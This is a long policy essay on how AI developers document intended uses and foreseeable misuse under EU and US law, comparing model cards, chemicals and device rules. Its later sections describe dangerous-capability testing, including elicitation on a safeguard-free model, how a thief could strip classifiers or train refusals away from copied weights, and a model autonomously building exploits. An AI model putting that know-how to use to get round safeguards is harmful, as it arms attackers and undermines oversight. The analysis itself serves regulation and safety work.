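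The law firm White & Case, in its *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), criticizes the Act for not making clear whose intention counts, or whether a company must state it in advance or officials can infer it. The definition answers the first complaint by naming the provider. The second complaint is fairer, because the words "as specified in" suggest that the provider must have expressed the purpose somewhere but leave unclear how explicitly. A promotional video of a nurse using a chatbot on a ward might be enough, even if nobody in it says that the chatbot is for hospitals.

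The definition covers AI systems, not models. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation for a system the Act treats as high-risk, such as the recruitment software, to begin with "its intended purpose". The Act also recognises a "general-purpose AI system", which is built on a general-purpose model and can serve various purposes. The provider of a public chatbot, for example, has no single context of use to describe.

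### From purposes to tasks

For general-purpose models, the EU AI Act's *Annex XI* requires developers to state "the tasks that the model is intended to perform", rather than its "purpose". They must also describe the type and nature of the AI systems that can incorporate the model, and provide their acceptable-use policies, which are their rules for users. *Annex XII* requires them to give downstream developers the same information.

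Describing a model's use as a task leaves out the context that a purpose includes. For example, ranking applicants for sales jobs is a purpose. The underlying task is comparing pieces of text, which a model also does when it sorts insurance claims or marks essays. The item on types of system restores some of the missing context because it covers the products the model could go into.

The EU Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form*, which developers may use to meet these duties, presents the annex's requirements as boxes to fill in. Under "Intended uses", a developer describes the uses it intends, the uses it restricts or prohibits, or both. The entry should match what the developer has said in its instructions, terms and conditions, promotional and sales material, and technical documentation. The form recommends 200 words, half the length it recommends for describing the training process.

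The form offers nine examples of intended uses. Translation and scheduling are fairly specific, but others are as broad as "data analysis" and "variety of natural language tasks". A developer could fairly describe most large models on the market by copying all nine examples, which takes 20 words. "Data analysis" covers a shop's sales figures, a hospital's patient records and a police force's phone logs.

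A developer that lists restrictions can say even less about what its model is for. The form has a separate box for the acceptable-use policy, so the developer can fill both boxes with much the same text and never state a purpose. The list also excludes anything that EU or international law already forbids, so a developer whose policy mainly prohibits crimes has little to write. Annex XI requires developers to state the intended tasks and doesn't let them list restrictions instead. Since following the code doesn't prove compliance with the Act, the AI Office could presumably still ask for those tasks.

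The developer may also enter "N/A" if describing uses is incompatible with the nature of its licence. This option probably exists because many open licences let people use a model for anything. Such a licence conflicts with a list of prohibited uses, but the developer can still describe intended ones. Google released its Gemma 4 models under Apache 2.0, one such licence, yet Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* calls them "well-suited for tasks like text generation, coding, and reasoning". NVIDIA, which also offers the model, notes that Google's card for it describes a broad set of intended uses. An official who received "N/A" could reasonably ask why the developer couldn't provide a similar description. The option will seldom matter, since the Act exempts many open models from this documentation.

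The box on types of AI system offers a similar choice. A developer lists either systems that can incorporate the model or systems that should not, in up to 300 words. The second option is likely to produce the more useful answer because it requires a judgement about risk, whereas nearly any system can technically incorporate a general-purpose model. Among the form's eight examples, "decision support systems" would cover both a diagnostic aid and a recruitment tool, but an official could at least work out from "surveillance" or "cybersecurity" which colleagues to contact.

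A vague entry also weakens the part of the form where developers must describe how they looked for unsuitable training data "considering the model's intended uses". If the intended use is a variety of language tasks, very little text is unsuitable, apart from material that is illegal or harmful whatever the use.

### What developers published in 2026

The EU Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter* only encourages developers to consider making this information public. Outsiders mostly have to rely on model cards and on system cards, which are longer reports on a model's tests and safeguards. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose appropriate and inappropriate use cases. The following April, Fortune (2025) reported that the company still hadn't published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its latest model.

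California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires developers to state both intended uses and restrictions, which gives them less choice than the European form does. They may state these in a system card or model card. The section's ban on materially false or misleading statements covers catastrophic risk and large developers' compliance with their own safety frameworks, but not intended uses.

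Google's model cards have a heading for intended use. Under it, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a card from August, recommends the model for "users, developers, and enterprises" and lists four use cases, "agentic workflows, complex video reasoning, coding tasks, and enterprise workflows". In an agentic workflow, the model carries out a series of steps by itself. The first phrase excludes nobody, and "enterprise workflows" could mean payroll, hiring or loan approvals. An official could learn more by comparing the entry with the one in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), from May. The older list is similar but omits video, which shows that Google had started to recommend the newer model for video analysis.

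The table of test results in the August card is more specific than the statement of intended use. It includes scores for complex legal work, web development and bioinformatics research. Google chose which results to advertise, though they aren't statements of purpose. A regulator of legal services would learn more from the table than from the phrase "enterprise workflows".

For acceptable uses, the August card refers readers to the card for an earlier model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes them. It states that the model "should not be integrated into certain systems", wording that closely resembles the European form's. But it then describes those systems by their conduct, such as engaging in illicit activities or spreading misinformation. A hiring tool and a homework app could both do these things, so the list restricts how any product may behave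 without ruling out any type of product.

Google has a practical reason to be brief, since Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index shows 16 cards for Gemini models that the company published or updated between February and early November 2026. Google can be more precise when a model has a narrower job. Its July card for Gemini Robotics ER 2 (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a model that specialises in reasoning for robots, including spatial understanding and checking whether a physical task has succeeded. An authority responsible for factory machinery would immediately see that the model was relevant to its work.

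Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages but has no heading for intended uses. A short section refers readers to Anthropic's Usage Policy, which covers prohibited uses and the company's requirements for high-risk uses. The requirements are more informative about intended use than the prohibitions, because they identify uses that the developer accepts but considers risky enough to need conditions.

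The card is more informative about who gets the model. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these restrictions in Mythos for vetted people and organisations. Claude Security, which scans a business customer's software for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review, also runs on Mythos. These details would not fit naturally into a list of tasks, but they show a regulator that Anthropic intends the model for security and life-science work and considers some of that work dangerous. They also show how Anthropic decides whom to trust.

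OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, opens with a safety overview and states that the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This is important information about a capability, but it doesn't tell an official what OpenAI wants customers to do with the model. A later entry in the card's change log comes closer by introducing "dots", a product that runs on Astra, as "always-on agents built to handle everything", though taken literally that description includes every possible use.

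OpenAI's marketing gives a clearer idea of how people should work with the model. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, tells customers they can "delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment", which encourages them to supervise the model less closely. The level of supervision is a condition of use, which the AI Act's definition includes but lists of tasks leave out.

### Hard cases

A developer might say its model is for "any lawful purpose". On the European form, it could enter that phrase under intended uses. If it chose to list restrictions instead, it might have nothing to enter, because the form excludes uses that EU or international law already forbids. But the phrase only expresses a permission, so an official would still need to find out what the developer designed the model to do and which customers it is selling to. Under the American device rules, a maker that intended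 every use would have to write directions for every use, so few makers would want to claim that intention.

A developer's marketing can also contradict its terms. For example, a chatbot's terms might exclude medical advice, while a father in its advertisement shows it a photograph of his child's rash. The American rule expressly treats advertising as evidence of intent and gives disclaimers no special weight. The AI Act's definition lists promotional material alongside instructions and technical documentation, but doesn't specify which prevails if they conflict. The European form adds terms and conditions to the list. A developer that copied only its terms into the form would therefore leave out a use it had advertised, and the AI Office would have good grounds to call the entry incomplete.

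The hardest case is a use that the developer prohibits but that is common in practice. Suppose the terms forbid customers to reject job applicants without human review, and the developer finds that one business customer in ten does so anyway. Under the European definition, the intended purpose stays the same because the developer's materials haven't changed. The practice would count as misuse under the Act if it was reasonably foreseeable.

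The American approach gives more weight to what the developer knows, but a company doesn't acquire a new intention solely because it knows that doctors use its authorised device for an unapproved purpose. This exception makes sense for doctors because, as FDA Law Blog pointed out, the medical profession shares responsibility for the safety of devices. A recruiter using a chatbot has no comparable training or duty. If officials applied the same reasoning to AI, the developer's response to misuse would matter more than the wording of its policy. A prohibition is believable if the developer warns customers who break it and closes the accounts of repeat offenders, but not if it builds them a faster way to send rejections.

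### Are broad statements good enough?

Broad statements of intended use are more accurate than narrow ones. A statement that Claude Code was only for coding would have been out of date almost at once. Narrow statements can also be self-serving. A developer could list only translation, then treat every other use as its customers' responsibility. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI* explains that Google already makes customers responsible for following its policies when they build its models into their own products. Companies also have a reason to leave risky purposes out of their documents, because the European rules for high-risk systems depend on intended purpose.

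Broad statements of intended use can be criticized for ruling nothing out. A list such as "coding, agentic workflows and enterprise workflows" would describe Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra just as well as Gemini 3.7 Flash. An official reading such a list can't tell which regulator should see it or which tests to run first, and can rarely show that a developer has departed from it.

This objection is stronger, because a developer can accurately call a model general-purpose and still add which uses it trained the model for and which customers it is selling to. The European form already collects some of this in a different box, where developers state what they designed the model to optimise for. A developer that had put much of its training effort into legal work should say so there, and officials could compare that answer with the stated uses, much as the FDA looks at a device's design. The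 answer in that box doesn't go to downstream developers.

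## Alternative uses a developer can foresee

When an official asks about a model's alternative uses, the developer can mix up harmless uses that nobody planned, risky uses by people who mean well, and deliberate misuse. A coding assistant could have all three. One customer might use it to monitor tomato plants. A manager might give it 200 CVs and ask for the best ten, without noticing that it marks down applicants with gaps in their careers. A thief might ask it for software that steals passwords.

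A government would respond differently to each of these people. It can leave the gardener alone. A clear warning might help the manager, and so might a rule that a person must review every rejection. The thief will ignore warnings and rules, so the developer needs safeguards that work against someone trying to bypass them.

The same task can be harmless or harmful, so a useful answer has to describe who might use the model and where, as well as what the model would do.

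### Foreseeable misuse in the AI Act

Article 3(13) of the EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use of an AI system outside its intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The definition requires neither harm nor bad intent, so, read literally, it counts harmless unintended uses as misuse along with malicious ones. It also covers cases in which no person does anything unusual, such as when another company's scheduling software starts sending an AI assistant requests that the assistant's provider never planned for.

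Like the definition of intended purpose, this one applies to systems, not models. Providers of high-risk systems will have to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse, but amendments have postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company that supplies only a model has no equivalent duty. Developers of the most capable models must instead assess "systemic risk", which includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, security or fundamental rights that can spread at scale. They can therefore leave out uses whose effects would be small.

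How a provider describes its system helps determine whether a use counts as misuse. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude them, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes it. Companies therefore have good reason to consider alternative uses early, because they can exclude only the uses they have thought of. A company that advertises "an assistant for all office work" without considering recruitment could count as the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

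When a developer clearly excludes a use, the legal duties attached to that use can shift to the customer. CEE Legal Matters describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with Copilot, its office assistant, but an employee uses it to screen CVs anyway. The employer may then have changed the system's intended purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties for a use that Microsoft had foreseen. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb" because companies might not realise they had become providers.

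### Foreseeable use in product liability

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. It counts software as a product and AI system providers as manufacturers. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* gives 9 December as the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

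Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. That includes "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's loss of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. A tired programmer who approves a command without reading it seems closely comparable to the machine operator.

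Manufacturers can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect, because a warning doesn't make an unsafe product safe. A long list of alternative uses therefore offers little protection unless the developer also makes those uses safer. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. The company has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but not merely because it didn't look for it.

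The European Parliament and Council's directive limits compensation to death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. People can't claim under it for financial loss or discrimination alone, though other laws may allow them to.

A claimant with a plausible case can make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence, so an internal list of possible misuses could end up in court. It would still be poor advice to tell a developer not to write one, because the test is what the company could reasonably have foreseen, and a court may be less sympathetic to a company that never considered possible misuses.

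### "Known" uses in chemicals law

The main American law on industrial chemicals, the Toxic Substances Control Act, has a broader test. The Act defines a chemical's "conditions of use" as the circumstances in which it is "intended, known, or reasonably foreseen" to be made, processed, distributed, used or disposed of. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) determines these circumstances, and the EPA has generally not counted deliberate misuse among them.

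The law firm Bergeson & Campbell suggests that "intended" suits new chemicals, which are not yet on the market, while "known" suits existing ones, about which the EPA has reports. A popular AI model would move from the first situation to the second within days of its release. "Known" would be a valuable word in a law on AI because it covers uses that nobody could have predicted. A developer surprised by the tomato plants would still have to add them to its list once it learned of them.

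The term "reasonably foreseen" is more contentious. Engler (2026), in *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D*, told a Senate committee on behalf of an industry coalition that ambiguous terms, including this one, had caused significant problems in the EPA's reviews of new chemicals. He said the EPA restricts even biodegradable substances that are safe enough for its own list of safer ingredients, according to JD Supra's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review*. The EPA has proposed a rule that would let it exclude particular uses from its evaluations of existing chemicals, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*.

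The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would count a foreseen use only if it was "more likely than not". An opponent quoted by Bergeson & Campbell objected that the draft would make the EPA rely more on manufacturers' accounts of how their chemicals will be used.

Such a threshold would work badly for AI. When a product has millions of users, somebody will almost certainly try nearly every harmless use, so the list would fill up with trivial entries. Somebody using the model to help make a biological weapon might be much less likely than not, in which case the list would omit the use a government would care about most. A better test would consider how bad the outcome could be as well as how probable it is.

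### One coding assistant, three lists

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant to programmers. Its terms forbid customers from using it to write malware or screen job applicants, and its instructions tell them to read each command before approving it. The table applies the two European standards, and an imagined AI law that borrows the American chemicals test, to seven uses of the assistant.

| Use | Foreseeable misuse under the AI Act? | Could harm lead to compensation under the liability directive? | Counted under a chemicals-style test? |
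|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and fixing code | No, this is the intended purpose | Only for injury or damage to private property or data | Yes, as intended |
| Filing a tax return | Yes | No, the loss is purely financial | Yes, once foreseen or known |
| Recovering wedding photos from a disk | Yes | Yes, if the assistant destroys them | Yes, once foreseen or known |
| Controlling an oven | Yes | Yes, if it starts a fire | Yes, once foreseen or known |
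| Screening job applicants | Yes, or an intended use if the marketing is broad enough | No, not for discrimination alone | Yes, once foreseen or known |
| Approving an unread command that deletes an employer's database | Probably, because the instructions forbid it | No, the data is professional | Yes, as a foreseeable circumstance of coding |
| Writing malware | Yes | Doubtful, because the misuse is unreasonable | No, if regulators leave out deliberate misuse as the EPA does |

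The AI Act produces a long list of misuses but doesn't show which ones matter. The list produced by liability law is much shorter and depends on what gets damaged, so it includes misuses that damage someone's wedding photos but not those that damage an employer's database. A developer that prepared its answer with liability in mind could leave out recruitment altogether, and that answer would be of no use to an equality regulator.

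Only the AI Act's list clearly includes malware, though that is the use that would most worry a cyber-defence agency. An official who asks just for "foreseeable uses" may receive any of these lists. Officials would do better to ask separately about the mistakes ordinary customers are likely to make and about what a criminal might attempt.

### Notice before a new use

American chemicals law also covers uses that appear later. The EPA can designate a use of a chemical as a "significant new use" after weighing factors including how much the use would increase people's exposure and for how long, according to the text on GovInfo. Any company that wants to make or process the chemical for that use must then notify the agency at least 90 days beforehand. The agency reviews the notice to decide whether the use presents an unreasonable risk, without considering costs. Meanwhile, companies can keep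 selling the chemical for its existing uses.

The rules for new uses of chemicals would suit AI in some ways. A solvent can be safe in a sealed machine but dangerous in a household spray, just as a model can be safe for drafting emails but dangerous for choosing drug doses. A company planning a new use of a chemical has to give notice, even if it buys the chemical from another company, so the manufacturer doesn't have to predict everything its customers will do. A downstream developer that wanted to turn a coding model into a diagnostic tool could similarly notify a regulator.

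But a new industrial use of a chemical usually needs equipment, supplies and a business decision, whereas a new use of a model can begin when an employee types a sentence. The EPA also has to describe a significant new use in a rule before it can require notice of that use. Some of these rules cover every use not listed in the manufacturer's original notice. A similar rule for a coding assistant would have required notice before anyone used it for something other than coding, such as planning a holiday.

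The number of notices would also be a problem. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), the EPA had a backlog of 571 submissions on 1 June 2026 under the law's provisions on new chemicals and new uses. It had made only 13 findings in 2026 that a chemical or use was not likely to present an unreasonable risk. An AI regulator overseeing thousands of downstream developers could fall behind much faster. The idea would be more practical if it covered only a few commercial changes with serious consequences, such as selling a general model for medical diagnosis or connecting it to the controls of a power grid.

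### Medicines prescribed off label

Regulators approve a medicine for particular conditions and patients, but doctors may usually prescribe it for others, which is called off-label prescribing. For example, doctors prescribe propranolol, a drug for high blood pressure and heart conditions, to musicians with stage fright. In the United States, the manufacturer generally may not promote a drug for an unapproved purpose.

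The comparison shows that alternative uses can be valuable, and that people close to a problem often find them before the manufacturer does. A ban on every unapproved use would deprive some patients of good treatment. The limit on promotion could also apply to AI. A developer might let customers ask its chatbot about their symptoms but not advertise that use until it had tested the answers.

Medicine has protections that most uses of AI lack. Doctors are trained and take responsibility for what they prescribe, pharmacies record each prescription, and manufacturers must report serious unexpected side effects to the regulator, whatever the drug was used for. A medicine has also passed trials for at least one purpose, and some of the findings on safe doses and side effects will apply to other patients. By contrast, a model's excellent results in coding are little evidence of whether its medical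 advice is safe.

### Finding alternative uses before release

Developers often don't write down even the intended uses of their models. *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 32,000 model cards on the website Hugging Face, which found that developers had completed the sections on intended uses and on risks and limitations in only 17% to 23% of the cards.

One remedy is to make a specific person responsible for documenting alternative uses. In *Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022) propose the "hourglass model", a voluntary scheme to help organisations that develop or use AI apply laws and ethical principles to their individual systems. They developed it with companies and tested it at a large Finnish financial firm. One of its 67 tasks is to document both the system's intended use and its "possible other uses". The system's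 "owner" carries out this task and must also make sure that the organisation takes adequate measures against misuse.

Related tasks are to record other possible users and the people whom the system might affect, and to list the foreseeable misuses of each algorithm. Separating "other uses" from "misuses" improves on the AI Act's definition, because harmless unintended uses and harmful ones go on different lists. Regular reviews of the system also revisit how it is used, so the lists can be updated after release. But Mäntymäki and colleagues tell organisations what to record without explaining how to discover it, so a team could complete the task quickly and with little thought.

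ExploreGen is an attempt to supply the imagination. It uses a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, to generate uses of a technology and sort them by risk. Herdel and colleagues tried it on facial recognition and analysis, in three steps:

- They gave GPT-4 a list of 46 areas of life, most of them taken from the AI Act and six from a discussion among eight colleagues. Without the list, they expected the model to produce only the best-known uses. For each use it had to state the area, the purpose, the capability involved, who would operate the system and whom it would affect. It also had to judge whether the use already existed, was on its way or was unlikely.
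- A second prompt told GPT-4 to act as an experienced judge, gave it the text of the AI Act, and asked it to class each use as prohibited, high-risk, or limited or low risk.
- Separate software compared the uses with 3 million scientific papers to find any that researchers had overlooked.

GPT-4 listed 138 uses and rejected eight of them as unlikely, such as recognising faces to track people's carbon footprints. It classed 10 as prohibited, 66 as high-risk and 62 as limited or low risk. Sixteen of the uses did not appear in the papers, including identifying illegal loggers and verifying the identity of asylum seekers.

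Herdel and colleagues then asked 12 AI developers and 13 compliance experts to judge the results. A majority considered each of the 130 remaining uses realistic. The list also covered 96% of the 75 uses the researchers had found in 97 articles, counting loose matches. One of the three uses it missed was smart glasses that show the names and social media activity of people the wearer looks at. Such glasses seriously threaten privacy, so a list with high coverage can still omit an important use.

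The risk labels agreed with the majority of experts in 94.5% of cases, but the experts saw GPT-4's label and reasoning before giving their own view, which weakens this evidence. Herdel and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may simply have accepted the label. The experts agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 49% on a scale where zero is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is complete agreement. For example, GPT-4 labelled the identification of criminal suspects in video footage high-risk, but two experts wanted to prohibit it and a third thought it was low risk.

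The method is better at suggesting uses than at ruling them out. Herdel and colleagues warn that GPT-4's built-in safeguards may stop it from proposing dangerous uses, and that a long list can create a false sense of security. This makes the method least dependable for deliberate misuse. They also tested it only on facial recognition, a fairly narrow technology. The developer of a general-purpose model would need to repeat the exercise for each of the model's many capabilities. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4 and would probably suggest more uses, but somebody would still have to decide which ones deserved attention, and one developer in the study found 138 uses overwhelming.

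### Who should do the foreseeing

Original developers know their model, but they usually lack the capacity and specialist knowledge to adapt it to every industry, as Williams and colleagues point out. Downstream developers know the setting where the model will be used. For example, a company that sells software to hospitals knows that nurses work through the night and are often interrupted, so it can predict the mistakes they will make.

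That company may know little about how the original developer built the model, and may have access to it only through an API. It can also weaken a safeguard by accident. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data made models less safe. The hospital supplier could foresee the tired nurse on the night shift but miss that its own fine-tuning had made the model more likely to recommend a dangerous dose. The original developer might anticipate that effect of fine-tuning but not consider the conditions in which hospital staff would use the model.

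Williams and colleagues would first regulate the original developer, which would have to consider how others might modify its model and work out which changes could make the risk unacceptable. If that and voluntary guidance didn't prevent enough harm, some downstream developers would have to register with an authority and state what they had changed and how they intended to use the model, so a government would learn about a use from the company that had chosen it. The duty to register would apply only to companies that had knowingly made significant changes to safeguards or had other reason to expect an unacceptable risk. It would not cover the manager with the CVs, or a company that builds a risky product on an unmodified model.

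Putting all the responsibility on the original developer also has drawbacks. Williams and colleagues warn that the developer might forbid modifications altogether, or monitor its customers closely enough to threaten their privacy.

It seems best to divide the work of predicting alternative uses by the kind of use. The original developer should take the lead on deliberate misuse, since it knows most about what the model can do, and safety tests can reveal dangers that planning missed. People who plan to misuse a model won't disclose that to anyone. Downstream developers should take the lead on mistakes by well-meaning people, provided that the original developer tells them about the model's weaknesses. Nobody needs to predict harmless uses, and a government interested in them can wait for usage data.

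European law gives the original developer a slight incentive to foresee too few changes. Both the AI Act and the liability directive define a "substantial modification" partly as a change that the developer didn't foresee in its initial assessment. Under the directive, a company that makes such a change outside the manufacturer's control and sells the result takes on a manufacturer's liability. The fewer changes the developer writes down, the more changes its customers could be responsible for. Officials could guard against this by asking the developer and several of its largest customers the same question about alternative uses and comparing the answers.

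## Uses discovered only in safety testing

Developers can list only the alternative uses that somebody has thought of. Safety tests sometimes reveal others, when testers give a model hard tasks and find that it can do more than anyone expected. These tests measure capabilities rather than uses, so to give a government something it can act on, the developer also has to judge who could exploit a capability and how much the model would help them.

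### From a suspicion to a report

Developers usually test for a dangerous use because they already suspect it. The model may have done unusually well during training, or an earlier model may have come close to posing the danger. Anthropic, for example, tests whether a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known biological weapons. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes these tests in detail.

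The next step is elicitation, the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. The finished product's safeguards usually make it refuse dangerous questions, so asking them reveals little. Anthropic therefore ran some tests on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and gave it search and research tools. For automated tests, staff studied the model's failures, rewrote their prompts to prevent them, and reported the highest score that any version achieved. They wanted to know what the model could do for a determined, skilled user, which may be far more than an ordinary customer would see.

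The measured result needs a baseline. In one trial, Anthropic gave biologists with doctoral-level training but no background in weapons 16 hours to write instructions for a difficult, published virology procedure. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. People who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than a group that had only the internet, but nobody wrote a complete set of instructions.

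Someone must then judge who could exploit the capability and how much it would help them. Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to rate the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which means the model provided specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Based on these ratings, the developer can tell an official that a trained person could use the model to work faster but would still need substantial outside expertise, which the official would find much more meaningful than a figure such as "4.3 critical failures."

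The judgement depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares the help a model gives with what people could do using the tools of 2023. A developer that compared each model with last year's could report a small increase every time, even if the total increase was large. Mythos Preview did so well on many standard tests that they no longer showed its limits, and its system card acknowledges that the company relies increasingly on subjective judgements.

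Finally, the developer decides whether and when to tell the government. The laws in force mostly set deadlines for releases and incidents, not for alarming test results, so a developer that gets such a result months before release has considerable discretion.

### Why a blocked capability still counts

The American reporting rule proposed in 2024 covered models regardless of their safeguards, and it included models that "could be easily modified" to be dangerous. A safeguard is often separate from the capability it blocks. For example, a classifier that screens requests may run on the developer's own servers, so a thief who copied the model's weights would not get the classifier. If the developer had also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, the thief could try to train the refusals away. The Federal Register notice gives theft and misuse by foreign adversaries as reasons for wanting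 developers' test results.

Under this definition, a developer has to report a potential use even if nobody is using the model that way, the developer forbids it, and customers can't do it. Claude Fable 5.1 has stricter safeguards than Claude Mythos 5.1, but it would still meet the definition if Mythos 5.1 did. The definition lets officials prepare before anybody is harmed, and a developer can't avoid the question by adding a filter.

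The proposal's weakness is that it doesn't define "easily". A security specialist with a large budget might easily make a change that most people couldn't. In practice, the proposal avoided arguments about the word by basing the duty to notify the government on the amount of computation used in training. Companies would not have had to decide whether their models were easy to modify, but a smaller model with the same dangerous skill would have been exempt.

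### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic did not plan for Mythos Preview to be skilled at attacking computers, but early in training there were signs that the model would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before allowing wide internal use, which began on 24 February 2026.

Testers then put programs in an isolated environment, gave the model access to the code and asked it in a short prompt to find a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to check whether possible flaws were real and wrote a report, which another copy of the model reviewed. The testers concentrated on flaws that nobody had discovered before, because the model couldn't have memorised those from its training data.

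It found such flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unfixed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. The search that found it took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

The model could also turn flaws into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 had done this with a set of Firefox browser flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Cheng and colleagues were most concerned that the model could combine the parts of an attack into a complete sequence. It also didn't need an expert user. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack the next morning.

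#### Whom Anthropic told

Anthropic briefed senior officials across the US government before any external release of its Mythos model, according to a statement in heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. Co-founder Jack Clark confirmed the briefing in an interview reported by Çelebi (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* lists the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency among those briefed, and reports that the National Security Agency received access to the model.

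The phrase "before any external release" leaves the date uncertain. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, but some partner companies had already been using it for several weeks. A reporting rule would need to define such a phrase, because officials could do a lot with an extra month.

The briefing also didn't get the model to every agency that might need it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA, which helps protect banks and power plants, still had no access, although some other agencies were using the model. In June, Defense One (2026) described CISA's access as imminent. The agency had apparently known about the capability for at least two months without being able to use it to look for flaws.

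Anthropic did all this while suing the Department of Defense. Relations had collapsed after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic deserves credit for briefing the government anyway, but another company in such a dispute might have told officials less.

#### How Anthropic limited access

Anthropic did not offer the model to the public, although its own safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme in which 11 other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. More than 40 further organisations received access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

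Within six weeks of the model's first internal use, Anthropic's terms limited these partner organisations to using it for cybersecurity, a capability the company had not planned. Anthropic monitored them for misuse but didn't block suspicious requests, because a defender often needs to do what an attacker does. By June it had extended the programme to more companies and to other countries, and in October it replaced the programme with three levels of access for security professionals who qualify.

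#### Was the danger exaggerated?

The Next Web describes Anthropic's announcement as partly "theatre". It cites a test by Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, in which eight much smaller models detected one of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as a major discovery. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, discusses another argument, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and was released without causing a catastrophe.

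Fort's test is a good reason to doubt that finding flaws was new. It is weaker evidence on whether turning them into complete attacks was new, and those attacks worried Anthropic's testers most. The comparison with GPT-5.5 suggests that Anthropic's lead was short, but that would hardly reassure a government, since two companies would then have the same capability. The absence of a catastrophe is some evidence about actual use, though safeguards and software fixes could also explain it.

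Outsiders could not settle the question in April by inspecting the flaws, because more than 99% of them had not yet been fixed and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published digital fingerprints of some reports, which will let readers confirm later that the company had those reports at the time.

### A second discovery in the same model

The flaws Anthropic described in April were programmers' mistakes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, showed that Mythos Preview could also find flaws in the mathematics that keeps data secure.

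The main result was an attack on HAWK, a method for proving that a digital message is genuine. HAWK was designed to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard, and had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview found the attack, which effectively halves HAWK's key strength, in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduces the expected computation needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Attacks on the larger versions remain impractical.

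These figures help in judging who could exploit the capability. A teenager doesn't have $100,000 to spend on one attack, but many governments and some criminal groups do. Money and access to the model mattered more than specialist knowledge. The supervising researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly advised on matters such as how to keep track of ideas.

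But the attack had no practical use because nobody had deployed HAWK. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and they withdrew it from consideration (Wetmore, 2026, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*). Wetmore considers this good news, since the review was meant to find such flaws before anybody relied on the method.

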